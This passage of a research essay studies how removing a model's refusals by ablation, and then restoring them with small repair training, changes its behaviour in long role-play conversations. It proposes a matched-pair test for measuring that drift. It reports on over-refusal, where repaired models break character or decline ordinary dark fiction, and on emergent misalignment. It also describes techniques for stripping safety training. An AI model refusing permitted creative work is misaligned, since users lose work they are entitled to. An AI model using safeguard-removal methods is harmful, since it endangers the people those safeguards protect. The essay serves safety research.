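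*CHARM* also separates recognising a character's limits from obeying them, which would help to show what an edit had damaged. Researchers could ask both versions of a model, outside the role-play, whether a lighthouse keeper in 1912 could know about satellites, and then ask each version to explain satellites as Marta. If the edited version answered the first question correctly but still had Marta explain satellites, the edit would have weakened its restraint in character rather than its knowledge of the period.

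A character can also reveal knowledge it shouldn't have without answering a direct question. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) examines whether characters' own speech and choices use facts they couldn't know, and reports that small formatting changes can determine whether a model avoids using such facts. Both versions in a matched pair would therefore need identically formatted prompts.

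To test whether a character resists other characters, researchers could use the villain in *RoleFUZZER*, whose listed failures include becoming friendly and agreeing to an alliance. Marta's insistence that her lamp burns oil would be a milder test. Each test should also include moments when the character ought to agree, so that a model can't get full marks by making every character stubborn.

Strengthening a persona can also increase refusals. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* describes a method that compares a model's output probabilities under the character's prompt and a default prompt, then amplifies the difference. Without retraining, this raised refusal rates by up to 45 percentage points on OffTopicEval, which tests whether a model declines requests outside its assigned task. Removing refusals would make a model less likely to decline when its character should.

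In the tower scene, Claude's largest single deduction as the villain Maeve was for giving away the location of the key, and the deduction for her rage was smaller. An ablated model might write her threats and lies with more conviction but still have her tell her rival where the key is as soon as he asks.

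## Does repair restore the original behaviour or only the refusals?

A little further training can bring back most of a model's refusals, but researchers have hardly tested whether the rest of its behaviour comes back. Studies of repair mostly test models on exam questions and lists of harmful requests.

### How little training brings refusals back

*When Safety Routing Breaks* studies two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, that researchers damaged with harmless training data and then repaired. They first gave the models extra safety training, after which neither carried out any of a standard set of harmful requests. Training on 100 ordinary instructions then raised the harmful-compliance rate of one Llama version to 85.7%. Ten safety examples, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal, brought the rate back to zero. When the damage came from 5,000 ordinary instructions, 50 safety examples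 were enough.

Repair is probably this quick because the damaged models still had most of what they needed to refuse. In one test, the researchers changed no weights and began each reply with an apology. Compliance fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in that Llama version, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in one that had received more safety training. In another test, they replaced the damaged model's final-layer activations at the start of its reply with the undamaged model's. This restored 96.9% of the model's preference for refusing words over complying ones.

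Both tests suggest that the damage mainly affects how a reply begins. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training also has its strongest effect there. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between a safety-trained Llama model and a base model without that training was about 1.8 at the first tokens of a reply and about 0.5 later. These figures compare positions within one reply, not turns of a conversation, but they help to explain how a brief repair could bring back the opening apology and change little else. The tokens that the base model still favoured were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, so safety training seems to alter a model's style as well as its refusals.

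In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful examples, which raised its compliance from 1.5% to 95.5%. They then repaired the model with a single example, in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and the model declines. After ten passes over that example, compliance was zero.

Another approach needs no examples of refusals. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, copied a small share of the weights back from the original model, then undid some of the copying where it might hurt performance on the fine-tuning task. Across 125 fine-tuned models, the average harmful-compliance rate fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, and task performance fell by 2.93%. This is the most literal kind of restoration, but it leaves most of the fine-tuned weights in place so that the model keeps its new skill.

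### What stays different after a repair

A model can regain its refusals and still be far from its original in other ways. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, one Llama version would have seemed fully restored to someone who checked only its refusals. But its score on the MMLU exam, where guessing would give about 25%, fell from 66.5% to 30.6% after the damaging training on 5,000 ordinary instructions, and was only 32.7% after the repair. The paper describes exam performance as broadly stable during recovery, which is mostly true, but this model's score stayed near its damaged level.

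The results in *Safety at One Shot* look much better. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B to write database queries, then repaired it, and tested it at each stage with MMLU and with MT-Bench, the two-turn conversation test. The model scored 7.16 out of 10 on MT-Bench before the training, 7.15 after it and 7.16 after the repair, and its MMLU scores were equally steady. The repair therefore did no measurable harm, but these results can't show whether it restores conversational quality, because the training had not reduced that quality.

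MT-Bench could also miss a change in role-play, because role-play is only an eighth of its questions and the study reports a single average. If role-play scores fell by 0.4 points, the average would fall by 0.05, and slightly better answers elsewhere could offset that drop.

Some repaired models refused more than their originals. Mistral 7B carried out 23.6% of harmful requests as released, 98.5% after training on harmful examples, and 16.4% after the one-example repair. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 12.1%, 98.8% and 10.0%. The researchers count this as recovery, and it is an improvement on a safety test. But a model that refuses more harmful requests than its original may also refuse more harmless ones, which the study did not measure.

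One of their experiments comes close to testing a persona. They trained models to describe themselves as an absolutely obedient agent and to open every answer by agreeing. Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 84.5%, and the repair brought it down to zero. The study reports only how these models responded to harmful requests, so it's unclear whether the repaired Llama still called itself an obedient agent. A model could refuse every harmful request and still describe itself that way when a user asked who it was.

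### Whose refusals come back?

The data used for a repair seem to determine which refusals return. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, compared six fine-tuning methods. Four train the model to reproduce example answers, and the other two, both forms of preference tuning, train it to favour the better of two answers to the same question. The researchers weakened the refusals of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, repaired both with up to 950 examples, and tested them on 1,900 unsafe questions and four exams.

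The damaged models differed widely in which kinds of harmful request they carried out. After repair they were much more alike, regardless of the model or method, and the pattern changed with a different set of repair examples. This suggests that repair teaches a model the refusals in the repair data, which may differ from its original ones. A model that used to refuse more requests about privacy than about financial advice could do the opposite after repair and still have the same overall refusal rate.

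DPO, a form of preference tuning, generally restored the most safety but noticeably lowered Llama's exam scores. The researchers suggest that the other methods do less well because they copy the surface wording of the training answers. The study didn't measure tone, but if this explanation is right, those methods would also be more likely to change it, because a model that copies a few hundred polite refusals learns their phrasing as well as their purpose.

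Repair can also make a model less safe. Most attempts to weaken Gemma's refusals had failed, and when the researchers gave it more safety training anyway, three of the six methods made it less safe. They also put Llama through five rounds of damage and repair. Its exam scores declined modestly, and both the repairs and the attempts to undo them became less effective over the rounds. On model-sharing sites, where several people may have edited a version, two models with the same original and the same last repair could still differ because of the edits in between.

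### Refusals that return by another route

The repairs so far followed fine-tuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) instead ablated refusals and then trained the models on ordinary instructions. Repair was not their aim, but about 0.1% of the training answers were refusals. On 100 harmful prompts, the average refusal rate of the five models was 90% before ablation, 6% after it and 61% after the training. SOLAR 10.7B recovered fully, refusing 62% of the prompts after the training compared with 60% originally. In a separate set-up that used different data and a reward model to score the answers, the average stayed at 7%.

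The researchers then measured how much of the edit the training had undone, with the ratio

ρ = (‖dᵀW_trained‖ − ‖dᵀW_ablated‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_ablated‖)

Here d is the refusal direction, W is the weights, and ‖dᵀW‖ is how strongly the weights write along d. If that strength was 10 in the original model, 0 after ablation and 0.04 after training, ρ would be 0.004. The measured average was also 0.004, which means 99.6% of the edit was still in place when the models refused again.

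A low ρ is weaker evidence than it seems, because fine-tuning changes every weight only slightly, and slight changes can have large effects. Stronger evidence comes from comparing the small change that training made along the refusal direction with the pattern that ablation had deleted. The two barely resembled each other (a cosine similarity of 0.071), so the models had apparently learned to refuse in a new way instead of recovering the old one.

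SOLAR is therefore the clearest case of a model that matches the original on refusals but has not returned to its original state. Nobody knows whether a user would notice, because the judge read only the first 100 tokens of a single reply, and the two kinds of refusal might hold up differently when a user objects.

The same study shows that training restores some behaviours and leaves others alone. The researchers edited separate copies of the five models to shorten their replies. The ordinary training brought the refusal rates of the three ablated Llama models back to between 45 and 63%, but the replies of the three Llama models edited for length stayed as short as before, or became shorter. Glass and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained refusals but few examples that pushed towards longer answers. By the same reasoning, there is no particular reason to expect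 training only on refusals to restore a character's voice.

### Realignment after emergent misalignment

A model made broadly malicious by narrow harmful training can give malicious answers even to harmless questions, so repairing it mostly means correcting those answers rather than restoring refusals. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code until it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, then trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps, which they put at 120 examples, the share of malicious answers to 44 test prompts had fallen to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice.

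The recovery was less complete on a wider set of tests. All the bad behaviours became rarer, but some were still more common than in the original model after 180 steps. The version repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The researchers suggest that good data from an unrelated field mainly stops the bad behaviour from spreading, while the habit that caused it partly remains. A test of only general questions would not have revealed that habit.

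In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such recoveries last. They trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At regular points they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and the researchers counted an answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score was above 50.

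About 40 safe examples removed most of the misaligned answers, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring them back. But the safe answers in the data were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the repaired model could be misaligned again. In the abstract, they attribute most of the rapid realignment to the difference in length, but the detailed results better support a narrower conclusion, that this difference explains why the repair looked permanent.

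This doesn't overturn OpenAI's result, which came from a different model and different data. But a few dozen good examples may partly teach a model to write long, careful answers, and a judge could easily mistake that style for good values. In a role-play, the style would itself be a fault, because a character like Marta, who used to talk in short, dry sentences, would now explain herself at length.

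A list of harmful requests would have revealed little in either study. Rao and colleagues tried one and saw no strong sign of misalignment, even in the damaged model. Neither study tested whether a repaired model can keep assigned characters apart, an ability that Costa and Vicente found unstable after fine-tuning on code.

### Recovering quality after refusal ablation

Hobbyists call restoring a model's lost quality "healing", and the evidence that it works is mostly benchmark scores. In a well-known example, *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated*, the Hugging Face user mlabonne started with Daredevil 8B, a blend of several Llama 3 models. mlabonne ablated its refusals, applied DPO with about 40,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and compared the original, ablated and DPO-trained versions on four groups of tests.

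| Tests | Before ablation | After ablation | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval (school and professional exams) | 44.13 | 43.29 | 43.73 |
| GPT4All (mostly commonsense questions) | 73.52 | 73.33 | 73.60 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59.05 | 57.47 | 59.36 |
| BigBench (varied reasoning tasks) | 46.77 | 46.17 | 46.80 |
| Average | 55.87 | 55.06 | 55.87 |

The average score returned to exactly its original value, and mlabonne concludes that the tuning recovered the loss. But the individual benchmarks recovered unevenly. TruthfulQA, which had fallen furthest, ended slightly above its original score, while AGIEval regained only about half of what it had lost. The differences are small enough that some may be due to chance.

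A comparison with a tuned copy of the unablated Daredevil is also missing, and without it we can't tell whether tuning repaired the damage. Preference tuning can raise the scores of an undamaged model too. If the same tuning would have added 0.8 points to the unablated model, the ablated version would still be 0.8 points behind an equally tuned original, and the damage would remain despite the improvement.

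The page recommends the model for role-play but reports no test of role-play or conversation. Training on tens of thousands of preference pairs also teaches a model a style of answering, so the healed version could well be further from the original in conversation than the ablated one was, even with better exam scores. The page also gives no refusal count, and after Glass and colleagues' results, it isn't safe to assume that further training leaves an ablated model as compliant as it was. Training meant to recover quality could restore some refusals by accident, and the tester would then be comparing models that differ in both quality and refusals.

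### Why equal refusal rates don't show equal behaviour

Among these studies of repair, only one tested a repaired model for more than a single turn, and it stopped at two.

| Study | Repair | Longest test after repair | Persona tested | Compared with the model before damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Safety Routing Breaks* | 10 or 50 safety examples | 1 turn | No | Yes, on refusals and exams |
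| *Safety at One Shot* | One safety example | 2 turns | Only in MT-Bench's role-play questions | Yes, on refusals, exams and MT-Bench |
| Yang and colleagues | Weights copied from the original | 1 turn | No | Original's scores given |
| *The Art of (Mis)alignment* | Six fine-tuning methods | 1 turn | No | Mainly with the damaged model |
| Glass and colleagues | Ordinary training, not meant as repair | 1 turn | No | Yes, on refusals |
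| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | Secure code or health advice | 1 turn | No | Yes, on misaligned behaviour |
| Rao and colleagues | Safe financial advice | 1 turn | No | Only as curves over training |
| mlabonne | Preference tuning | 1 turn | No | Yes, on exams |

Even on single requests, two models with the same refusal rate can behave differently. If an original model and its repaired version each refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests, they may answer the same ten or two entirely different sets of ten. In the second case, one model refuses and the other answers on 20 requests, which the refusal rates don't show.

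The refusals can also differ in tone. If a user asks Marta how to make a poison from what is in her storeroom, the original model might have her remark that the last man to ask her that is no longer welcome on the rock, and go back to trimming the lamp. A repaired model might give a reply that also counts as a refusal but breaks character, like the training example in *Safety at One Shot*: "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines."

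It is harder to tell from a first reply whether a repaired model will keep refusing when a user asks again. The repair examples in these studies of refusals are mostly single exchanges, so they provide little training in refusing the same person twice. Suppose that the original and repaired versions both refuse 95% of first requests, so a test with single requests gives them identical scores. If the user keeps asking, the original refuses each repeat with the same 95% probability, but the repaired version's probability falls to 85%. After ten requests, the original would have refused every time in about 60% of conversations (0.95^10) and the repaired version in about 22% (0.95 × 0.85^9).

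The repaired model could also refuse more than the original. If it learned to refuse from a handful of blunt examples, it may apply the lesson too widely, and it has many chances to do so in a long story. It might decline to describe Anton's drowning, or interrupt a quarrel between two characters to recommend a helpline. Its score on harmful requests would be as good as the original's, but the user would still find it a worse companion for a dark story.

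## What would a direct test have to do?

A direct test would run an original model, its refusal-removed version and a repaired version through the same conversations, and measure whether the models diverge as the conversations get longer. Each study described so far includes parts of such a test, but none combines them all.

### Four versions

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, compared the right set of versions, though only on safety tests and short tasks. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and an abliterated version of it the same new safety training, in which a model practises against harmful requests that it writes itself. The last row of the table gives the share of AlpacaEval questions on which a judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4o's, corrected for answer length.

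| Result (%) | Original | Original, trained | Abliterated | Abliterated, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests carried out | 16.3 | 4.4 | 74.7 | 4.8 |
| Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | 98.4 | 93.6 | 99.2 | 80.6 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 24.7 | 21.4 | 19.7 | 16.3 |

The training restored the abliterated model's refusals, but its win rate ended 8.4 points below the original's. The same training lowered the original's win rate by 3.3 points, and the abliterated model was about 5 points behind the original both before either was trained and after both were. So the training restored refusals but left the damage to ordinary answers unchanged. Without the trained original as a fourth version, researchers would have had to guess how much of the 8.4 points came from the training.

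A direct test therefore needs a fourth version, the original model given the same training as the repaired one. A fifth version, with a random direction removed, would also be useful.

### The effect of length

Let Oₜ be the original model's average score at turn t and Mₜ the modified model's. The effect of length is the gap at turn t minus the gap at turn one:

L(t) = (Mₜ − Oₜ) − (M₁ − O₁)

Suppose a judge rates how well each model plays Marta on a scale from 1 to 5. Over 100 turns, the original falls from 4.5 to 3.8 and the modified version from 4.3 to 3.2. The gap between them grows from −0.2 to −0.6, so −0.4 of the final gap arose during the conversation. Testing only the first reply would reveal just a third of the final gap, while an evaluator who tested only the last reply would wrongly attribute the whole gap to the conversation. Because the original also lost 0.7 points, the modified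 model's drift is hard to interpret without comparing the two.

The subtraction assumes that a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale, which fails for scores near a ceiling.

A direct test should measure the gap at several points, such as turns 1, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 100, to find when it appears. The early turns matter most for ordinary use. Luz de Araujo and colleagues note that their 102-turn conversations are longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Role-play users may well talk for longer than most, but a gap that appears by turn 10 would still affect far more people than one that appears at turn 80.

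### Whose history is it?

By the hundredth turn, the modified model is reading 99 of its own replies. It may score lower because it now writes worse replies to any history, or because the history it has created is a worse one to continue. To separate the two, researchers can stop both conversations just before the last reply and have each model write that reply for each history. With invented scores again:

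| Who writes the last reply | On the original's history | On the modified version's history |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Modified version | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Changing the responder lowers the score by 0.2 on either history. Changing the history lowers it by 0.4 whichever model replies. These two effects add up to the final gap of −0.6. Real effects would rarely be this consistent. If the modified version did much worse than the original on its own history but no worse on the original's, a single figure for the responder effect would be misleading, so researchers should report all four scores.

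At turn one there is no history, so the whole gap of −0.2 comes from the responder. In this example the responder effect is still −0.2 at turn 100, so the edit itself did no more harm then than at turn one, and all the growth in the gap came through the history.

A fixed-history test would miss that growth. It gives both models the same earlier turns, so it compares scores within one column of the table, where the difference is −0.2 even with a history of 99 turns. Conditioning each model on its own conversation yields 3.8 and 3.2, which give the total gap but don't show how much of it came from the history.

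In role-play, the conversation history can affect a model's replies considerably. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) took five real role-play conversations of more than 20 turns and rewrote the character's side twice, once in vivid, specific language and once in bland, repetitive language. They kept every user message and plot event. Four models continued both versions, and their replies averaged 4.64 out of 5 after the vivid history and 4.30 after the bland one. The difference was 0.57 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and only 0.10 for GPT-5.1, so a bland history lowers some models' scores more than others'.

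The effect seems smaller when each request makes sense on its own. When Graf and colleagues replaced GPT-4's replies in their fixed histories with replies from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the win rates of six versions of Olmo changed by at most 2 points. How well the previous answer was written matters much less for a question about sports than for continuing a scene.

### What the judge reads

The history can also affect the judge. Zhu and colleagues tested this by swapping the history that the judge saw while leaving the reply unchanged. Replies written after the bland history scored 4.30 when the judge saw that history but 3.85 when it saw the vivid one, apparently because of the contrast. On average, continuing the vivid history improved a reply by 0.49 points, but showing the judge the vivid history lowered the reply's score by 0.16, which hid about a third of the real difference.

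The same tendency could make a modified model look better than it is. If its earlier replies were already flat, a flat fortieth reply would not stand out. The swap worked because both histories told the same story. It would not work for two live conversations, because Marta might mention a storm that happened in only one of them. Researchers could instead show the judge the character description, a list of the facts established so far and the latest exchange, without the earlier prose. Scoring a sample both ways would show how much the earlier prose affects the judge's scores.

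### The user's part in the history

A live user simulator reacts to what the model writes, so the two histories differ in the user's messages as well as the model's. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Lost in Delusion* when they tried different instructions for the tested model. After the opening turns, the simulated users said different things, so the comparison mixed the effect of the instructions with the effect of the conversations those instructions led to.

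A model can reply differently to the same message depending on what the user has already said. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) tested four models on identical messages after users had revealed more or less about themselves. It reports significant differences in 119 of 832 comparisons of the models' behaviour (14.3%). In one example, the model praised the user's explanation as a smart way to save energy, but after a history of deeper disclosures it called the same explanation a shield against what the user really felt.

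Running the test with two kinds of simulated user would separate the effect of the user's reactions from the effect of the model's own replies. In one set of conversations, the modified model would receive the same messages that the simulator sent to the original, in the same order, and write its own replies. Any history effect would then come from those replies. In the other set, the simulator would respond freely to each version. If the gap were −0.5 with the replayed messages and −0.6 with the free simulator, the user's reactions would account for about −0.1 of the gap.

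Li and colleagues used replayed messages to find out which earlier replies matter. They replaced one reply at a time with "Acknowledged" and let the model write the rest of the conversation again. Of 237 conversations that had gone badly, 63.7% had at least one reply whose replacement improved the final score, although most single replacements changed nothing. A matched-pair study could replace one of the modified model's replies with one from the original model instead of "Acknowledged". If the modified Marta promised in turn 12 that the fog would lift by noon, researchers could substitute the original's reply and see whether her later replies became more cautious.

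Each swap would need several runs. Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their most influential replacements twice more, with the model's sampling temperature at zero. Only 43 of the 60 had the same effect (helpful, harmful or neutral) in all three runs.

In their other experiment, which replaced all the earlier replies at once, they also padded the replacements to the length of the original replies to check whether the shorter history had caused the improvement. The improvement was almost the same (0.068 against 0.069). A matched-pair study would need a similar check, because a modified model that writes longer replies also has a longer history by turn 100.

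### Checking the files first

The models in a matched pair must differ only in the edit, but people who share modified models often change other things too. Fafuła found two such differences while preparing the study of stock predictions. Either could have led to a false conclusion about abliteration.

One was in the quantiser, the software that compresses a model's weights by storing them with less precision. A pilot used different quantisers for the original and the abliterated model. The abliterated model gave fewer low-confidence answers, which suggested that abliteration removes doubt. When both versions used uncompressed weights, the abliterated Gemma gave more low-confidence answers than the original. The pilot models had also seemed indecisive, because their five repeated answers did not all agree in 45% of cases, compared with 5 to 9% in the clean runs. Fafuła attributes most of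 that instability to the compression and to a more complex prompt.

The other problem was in the chat template, a file that combines the system prompt and the messages into the text the model reads. The abliterated Gemma came with an older template that wrapped the system prompt in brackets and turned its line breaks into visible characters, so the model read a garbled version of its instructions. Fafuła discarded the run and repeated it with the original model's template.

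Fafuła found the garbled prompt by comparing each pair's files and checking the token counts of the prompts the models received. Reading the replies would probably not have revealed it. For Qwen, the two versions' token counts matched in all 1,080 cases, even though their templates were written differently.

A test of long conversations should compare the full text that each version receives at every turn. A template may handle the first message correctly but mishandle earlier replies on later turns, or the software may drop the oldest turns from one version's input sooner than from the other's. A check of only the first turn would have missed the fault in the agent called Paul, whose description was present only on that turn. Researchers should also record the sampling settings and the input limit, and ask each version a few sensitive questions to confirm that nobody has swapped the labels.

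### When the simulator or the judge refuses

A modified model may write darker scenes than the original, and the models that play the user and score the replies can themselves refuse. Suppose each version plays a villain in 100 conversations, and the model playing the user breaks character in 5 with the original and 30 with the modified version, because the modified version's villain is more frightening. If the researchers drop those conversations, they will compare 95 of the original's conversations with the mildest 70 of the modified version's. If they keep them without noting the breaks, a simulated user who starts talking like an assistant may pull the villain out of character, and the researchers will wrongly blame the modification.

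When the model simulating the user refuses to continue, researchers should record the turn, keep the scores up to that point, and report how many conversations ended this way for each version of the model being tested. They can also check the results by replaying user messages written in advance, which doesn't require a simulator that might refuse.

A simulator that never refuses may still be a poor stand-in for a person. Zhu and colleagues asked a judge to tell a real user's message from a simulated one. A general model given a written profile of the user fooled the judge 24% of the time. Simulators of five real people, each trained on 730 to 860 of that person's messages, fooled it 56% of the time, where 50% would mean the judge was guessing. But those people had talked to only one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. They might behave differently with a model that refuses nothing, perhaps by testing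 its limits, and the simulators could not have learned that.

A judge can refuse to score a menacing reply, or it can lower the score for menace without saying so. Clear instructions should help. *RoleFUZZER*'s scoring guide, for example, gives a villain full marks for a "consistently threatening, contemptuous, or coldly amused tone" and marks down genuine sympathy for the player. Researchers could also test the judge beforehand on villain scenes by human writers, some good and some deliberately weak. A judge that scored a weak but gentle scene above a good one would be unsuitable.

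An abliterated model could be used as the judge to get round this, but its scores would need the same comparison with human scores as any other judge's. Fafuła's abliterated models were more optimistic than their originals on a task with nothing to refuse, and an optimistic judge might score generously.

### When the judge rewards compliance or length

Many rubrics give credit for doing what the user wants. Zhu and colleagues' general rubric has twelve parts, including one for serving the user's current intent and one for respecting the limits of the character's knowledge. If a user asks Marta about satellites, a full explanation scores well on intent but poorly on knowledge. A model that had lost the ability to decline in character could therefore keep the same overall score, so researchers should report the scores for such parts separately.

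Length is harder to handle, because extra length can bias the judge or be a real fault in the reply. Comparing replies of similar length would stop a judge from rewarding the wordier version. But Marta speaks in short, dry sentences, so an edit that makes her talkative reduces persona fidelity. Researchers should report the gap both with and without a correction for length.

Judges agree with one another more about single replies than about whole conversations. Zhu and colleagues had two other models rescore part of what GPT-5.5 had scored. These judges' rankings of 16 models correlated with GPT-5.5's at 0.84 to 0.92 for single replies, but only at 0.53 and 0.70 for whole conversations. Scores for single replies at fixed turns are therefore a safer main measure than one verdict on the whole conversation.

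Even a consistent judge may not measure what users enjoy. The five people in that study also rated their satisfaction with each reply. When a person had rated two replies from the same conversation differently, the general rubric identified the preferred one 48% of the time, no better than chance. A rubric that was built from the person's earlier ratings and also took their next message into account identified it 61% of the time. Because of these results and the poor match between judges and community votes on role-play, a direct test should ask people which version they would rather keep talking to.

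### How many conversations?

A hundred ratings from one conversation contain much less information than ratings from a hundred conversations. If Marta gets off to a bad start, her later replies will probably suffer as well. Statisticians describe this with the within-dialogue correlation ρ, which is 0 if two turns of the same dialogue are no more alike than turns of different dialogues, and 1 if all turns of a dialogue get the same score. For N ratings from dialogues of m turns each, the number of independent ratings that would carry as much information about the average is

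N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Eight dialogues of 100 turns give 800 ratings. If ratings within a dialogue have a correlation of 0.3, the 800 carry as much information as 800 / (1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 26, independent ratings. The table shows other ways to divide the same 800 ratings.

| Dialogues | Turns in each | Worth in independent ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 26 |
| 20 | 40 | 63 |
| 80 | 10 | 216 |

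Making the eight dialogues longer would hardly help. Even with unlimited turns, they would give no more information than 8 / 0.3, or about 27, independent ratings. These figures are only a guide, because the formula assumes that any two turns in a dialogue are equally alike, and neighbouring turns are probably more alike than distant ones.

The effect of length is a change within each dialogue, so anything that makes one dialogue better than another throughout cancels out. But each dialogue provides only one change from turn 1 to turn 100. Suppose that ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and that ratings in the same dialogue have a correlation of 0.3. The standard deviation is then √(2 × 0.7), or about 1.2, for the change in one dialogue, and about 1.7 for the difference between two versions' changes. With eight pairs of dialogues, the standard error of the average difference is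 0.6, which is larger than the size of the effect in the example (−0.4). A test would need about 140 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% level. Rating several samples of the reply at each chosen turn would reduce the number of pairs needed.

The analysis also has to treat the dialogue as the unit. Fafuła calculated uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole weeks at random, because decisions in the same week share news. A conversation study could draw whole pairs of dialogues instead. Aquilina and colleagues used a statistical model that gives each persona and each conversation its own starting level. The study also needs more than one character, because 140 pairs of conversations with one lighthouse keeper would support conclusions only about her.

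Before the main run, the researchers should write down which turns and measures they will compare and how they will handle broken conversations. A short pilot can show whether scores on each measure are far enough from the top and bottom of the scale to rise or fall.

### Four kinds of conversation

Neutral talk, role-play, emotional support and disagreement place different demands on a model, and an edit could affect how it handles one but not the others. Existing benchmarks could provide most of what is needed to test all four.

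| Conversation | Main measure | Starting point | Main change needed | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral talk | How often the late answer beats the same model's stand-alone answer | TurnWise, by Graf and colleagues | Add each version's own history and more than eight turns | People choose between the answers without knowing which is which |
| Role-play | Knowledge, style and staying in character, each from 1 to 5 | Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Add a user who reacts, and original characters | Readers score early and late replies from every version |
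| Emotional support | Whether a reply points a user in danger towards help | Aquilina and colleagues | Go beyond 16 turns and add replayed user messages | Clinicians score a sample |
| Disagreement | Whether a reply accepts a false claim | The same study's scale for confirming delusions | Use harmless claims, some of them true | People mark acceptance, correction or neither |

Graf and colleagues limited neutral talk to eight turns so that differences in how well models handle long texts would not affect the results. A test of conversation length has to run longer, but it can control for some of those differences by comparing each modified version with its original at the same turn, because both started with the same ability to handle long texts. EYT-Bench, by Gong and colleagues, could add a measure of whether the model still understands what the user wants. Researchers would have to turn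 off its rule that ends a conversation early once the simulated user reports reaching the goal twice in a row. Otherwise, if one version satisfied users sooner, its late turns would come only from its most difficult conversations.

Role-play has a similar problem with users who leave. Zhu and colleagues let their simulated users quit, which is realistic and worth recording as a result. To compare scores at turn 40, however, researchers also need conversations that continue even when the user would have quit. Their 300 character cards would suit the test, since 240 describe newly invented characters that a model can't have memorised. The standard instructions forbid graphic violence, which would hide some differences in dark fiction, so researchers would need to decide what the scenes may contain and give every version the same rule. Yi and colleagues' villains and heroes could also be used,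 but their models write a single continuation, so the task would have to be turned into a conversation.

To test emotional support, Aquilina and colleagues simulated users who move from casual talk through mild and moderate distress to thoughts of harming themselves or others. Each conversation has a second version in which the user also holds a delusional belief. In the last phase, OLMo 3 7B pointed users towards help in 37.2% of its replies without the delusion and 8.3% with it. But when the researchers asked models to assess the user's distress before replying, the models recognised it in at least 88% of turns in that phase, with or without the delusion. Asking a modified model to assess distress and then reply would show whether it had stopped noticing distress or had stopped acting on it.

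The judge in that study saw at most three earlier turns. In a longer conversation, it would need a record of earlier advice, because it could otherwise mark a reply down for not mentioning a doctor the model had recommended five turns before. The judge agreed well with people on whether a reply pointed to help (0.82, where 1 is perfect) but less well on four aspects of empathy (0.31 to 0.55), and people also agreed poorly with one another about empathy. Whether a reply points to help is therefore the better main measure, with empathy reported alongside it.

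To test disagreement, the user should make harmless claims, so that no version of the model has a reason to refuse. The user might insist that Marta's lamp is electric, that she has a sister, or that the boats left yesterday. Some claims should be true, so that agreeing is sometimes right. Researchers should also count how many false claims in a row a model accepts. In the delusional conversations, longer runs of accepting the user's premises were correlated with fewer suggestions of help (−0.44). If a modified model playing Marta accepts a false claim about the lamp in turn 10, the test should show whether it also accepts one about the sister in turn 20, and whether the original model does too when it continues from the modified model's conversation.
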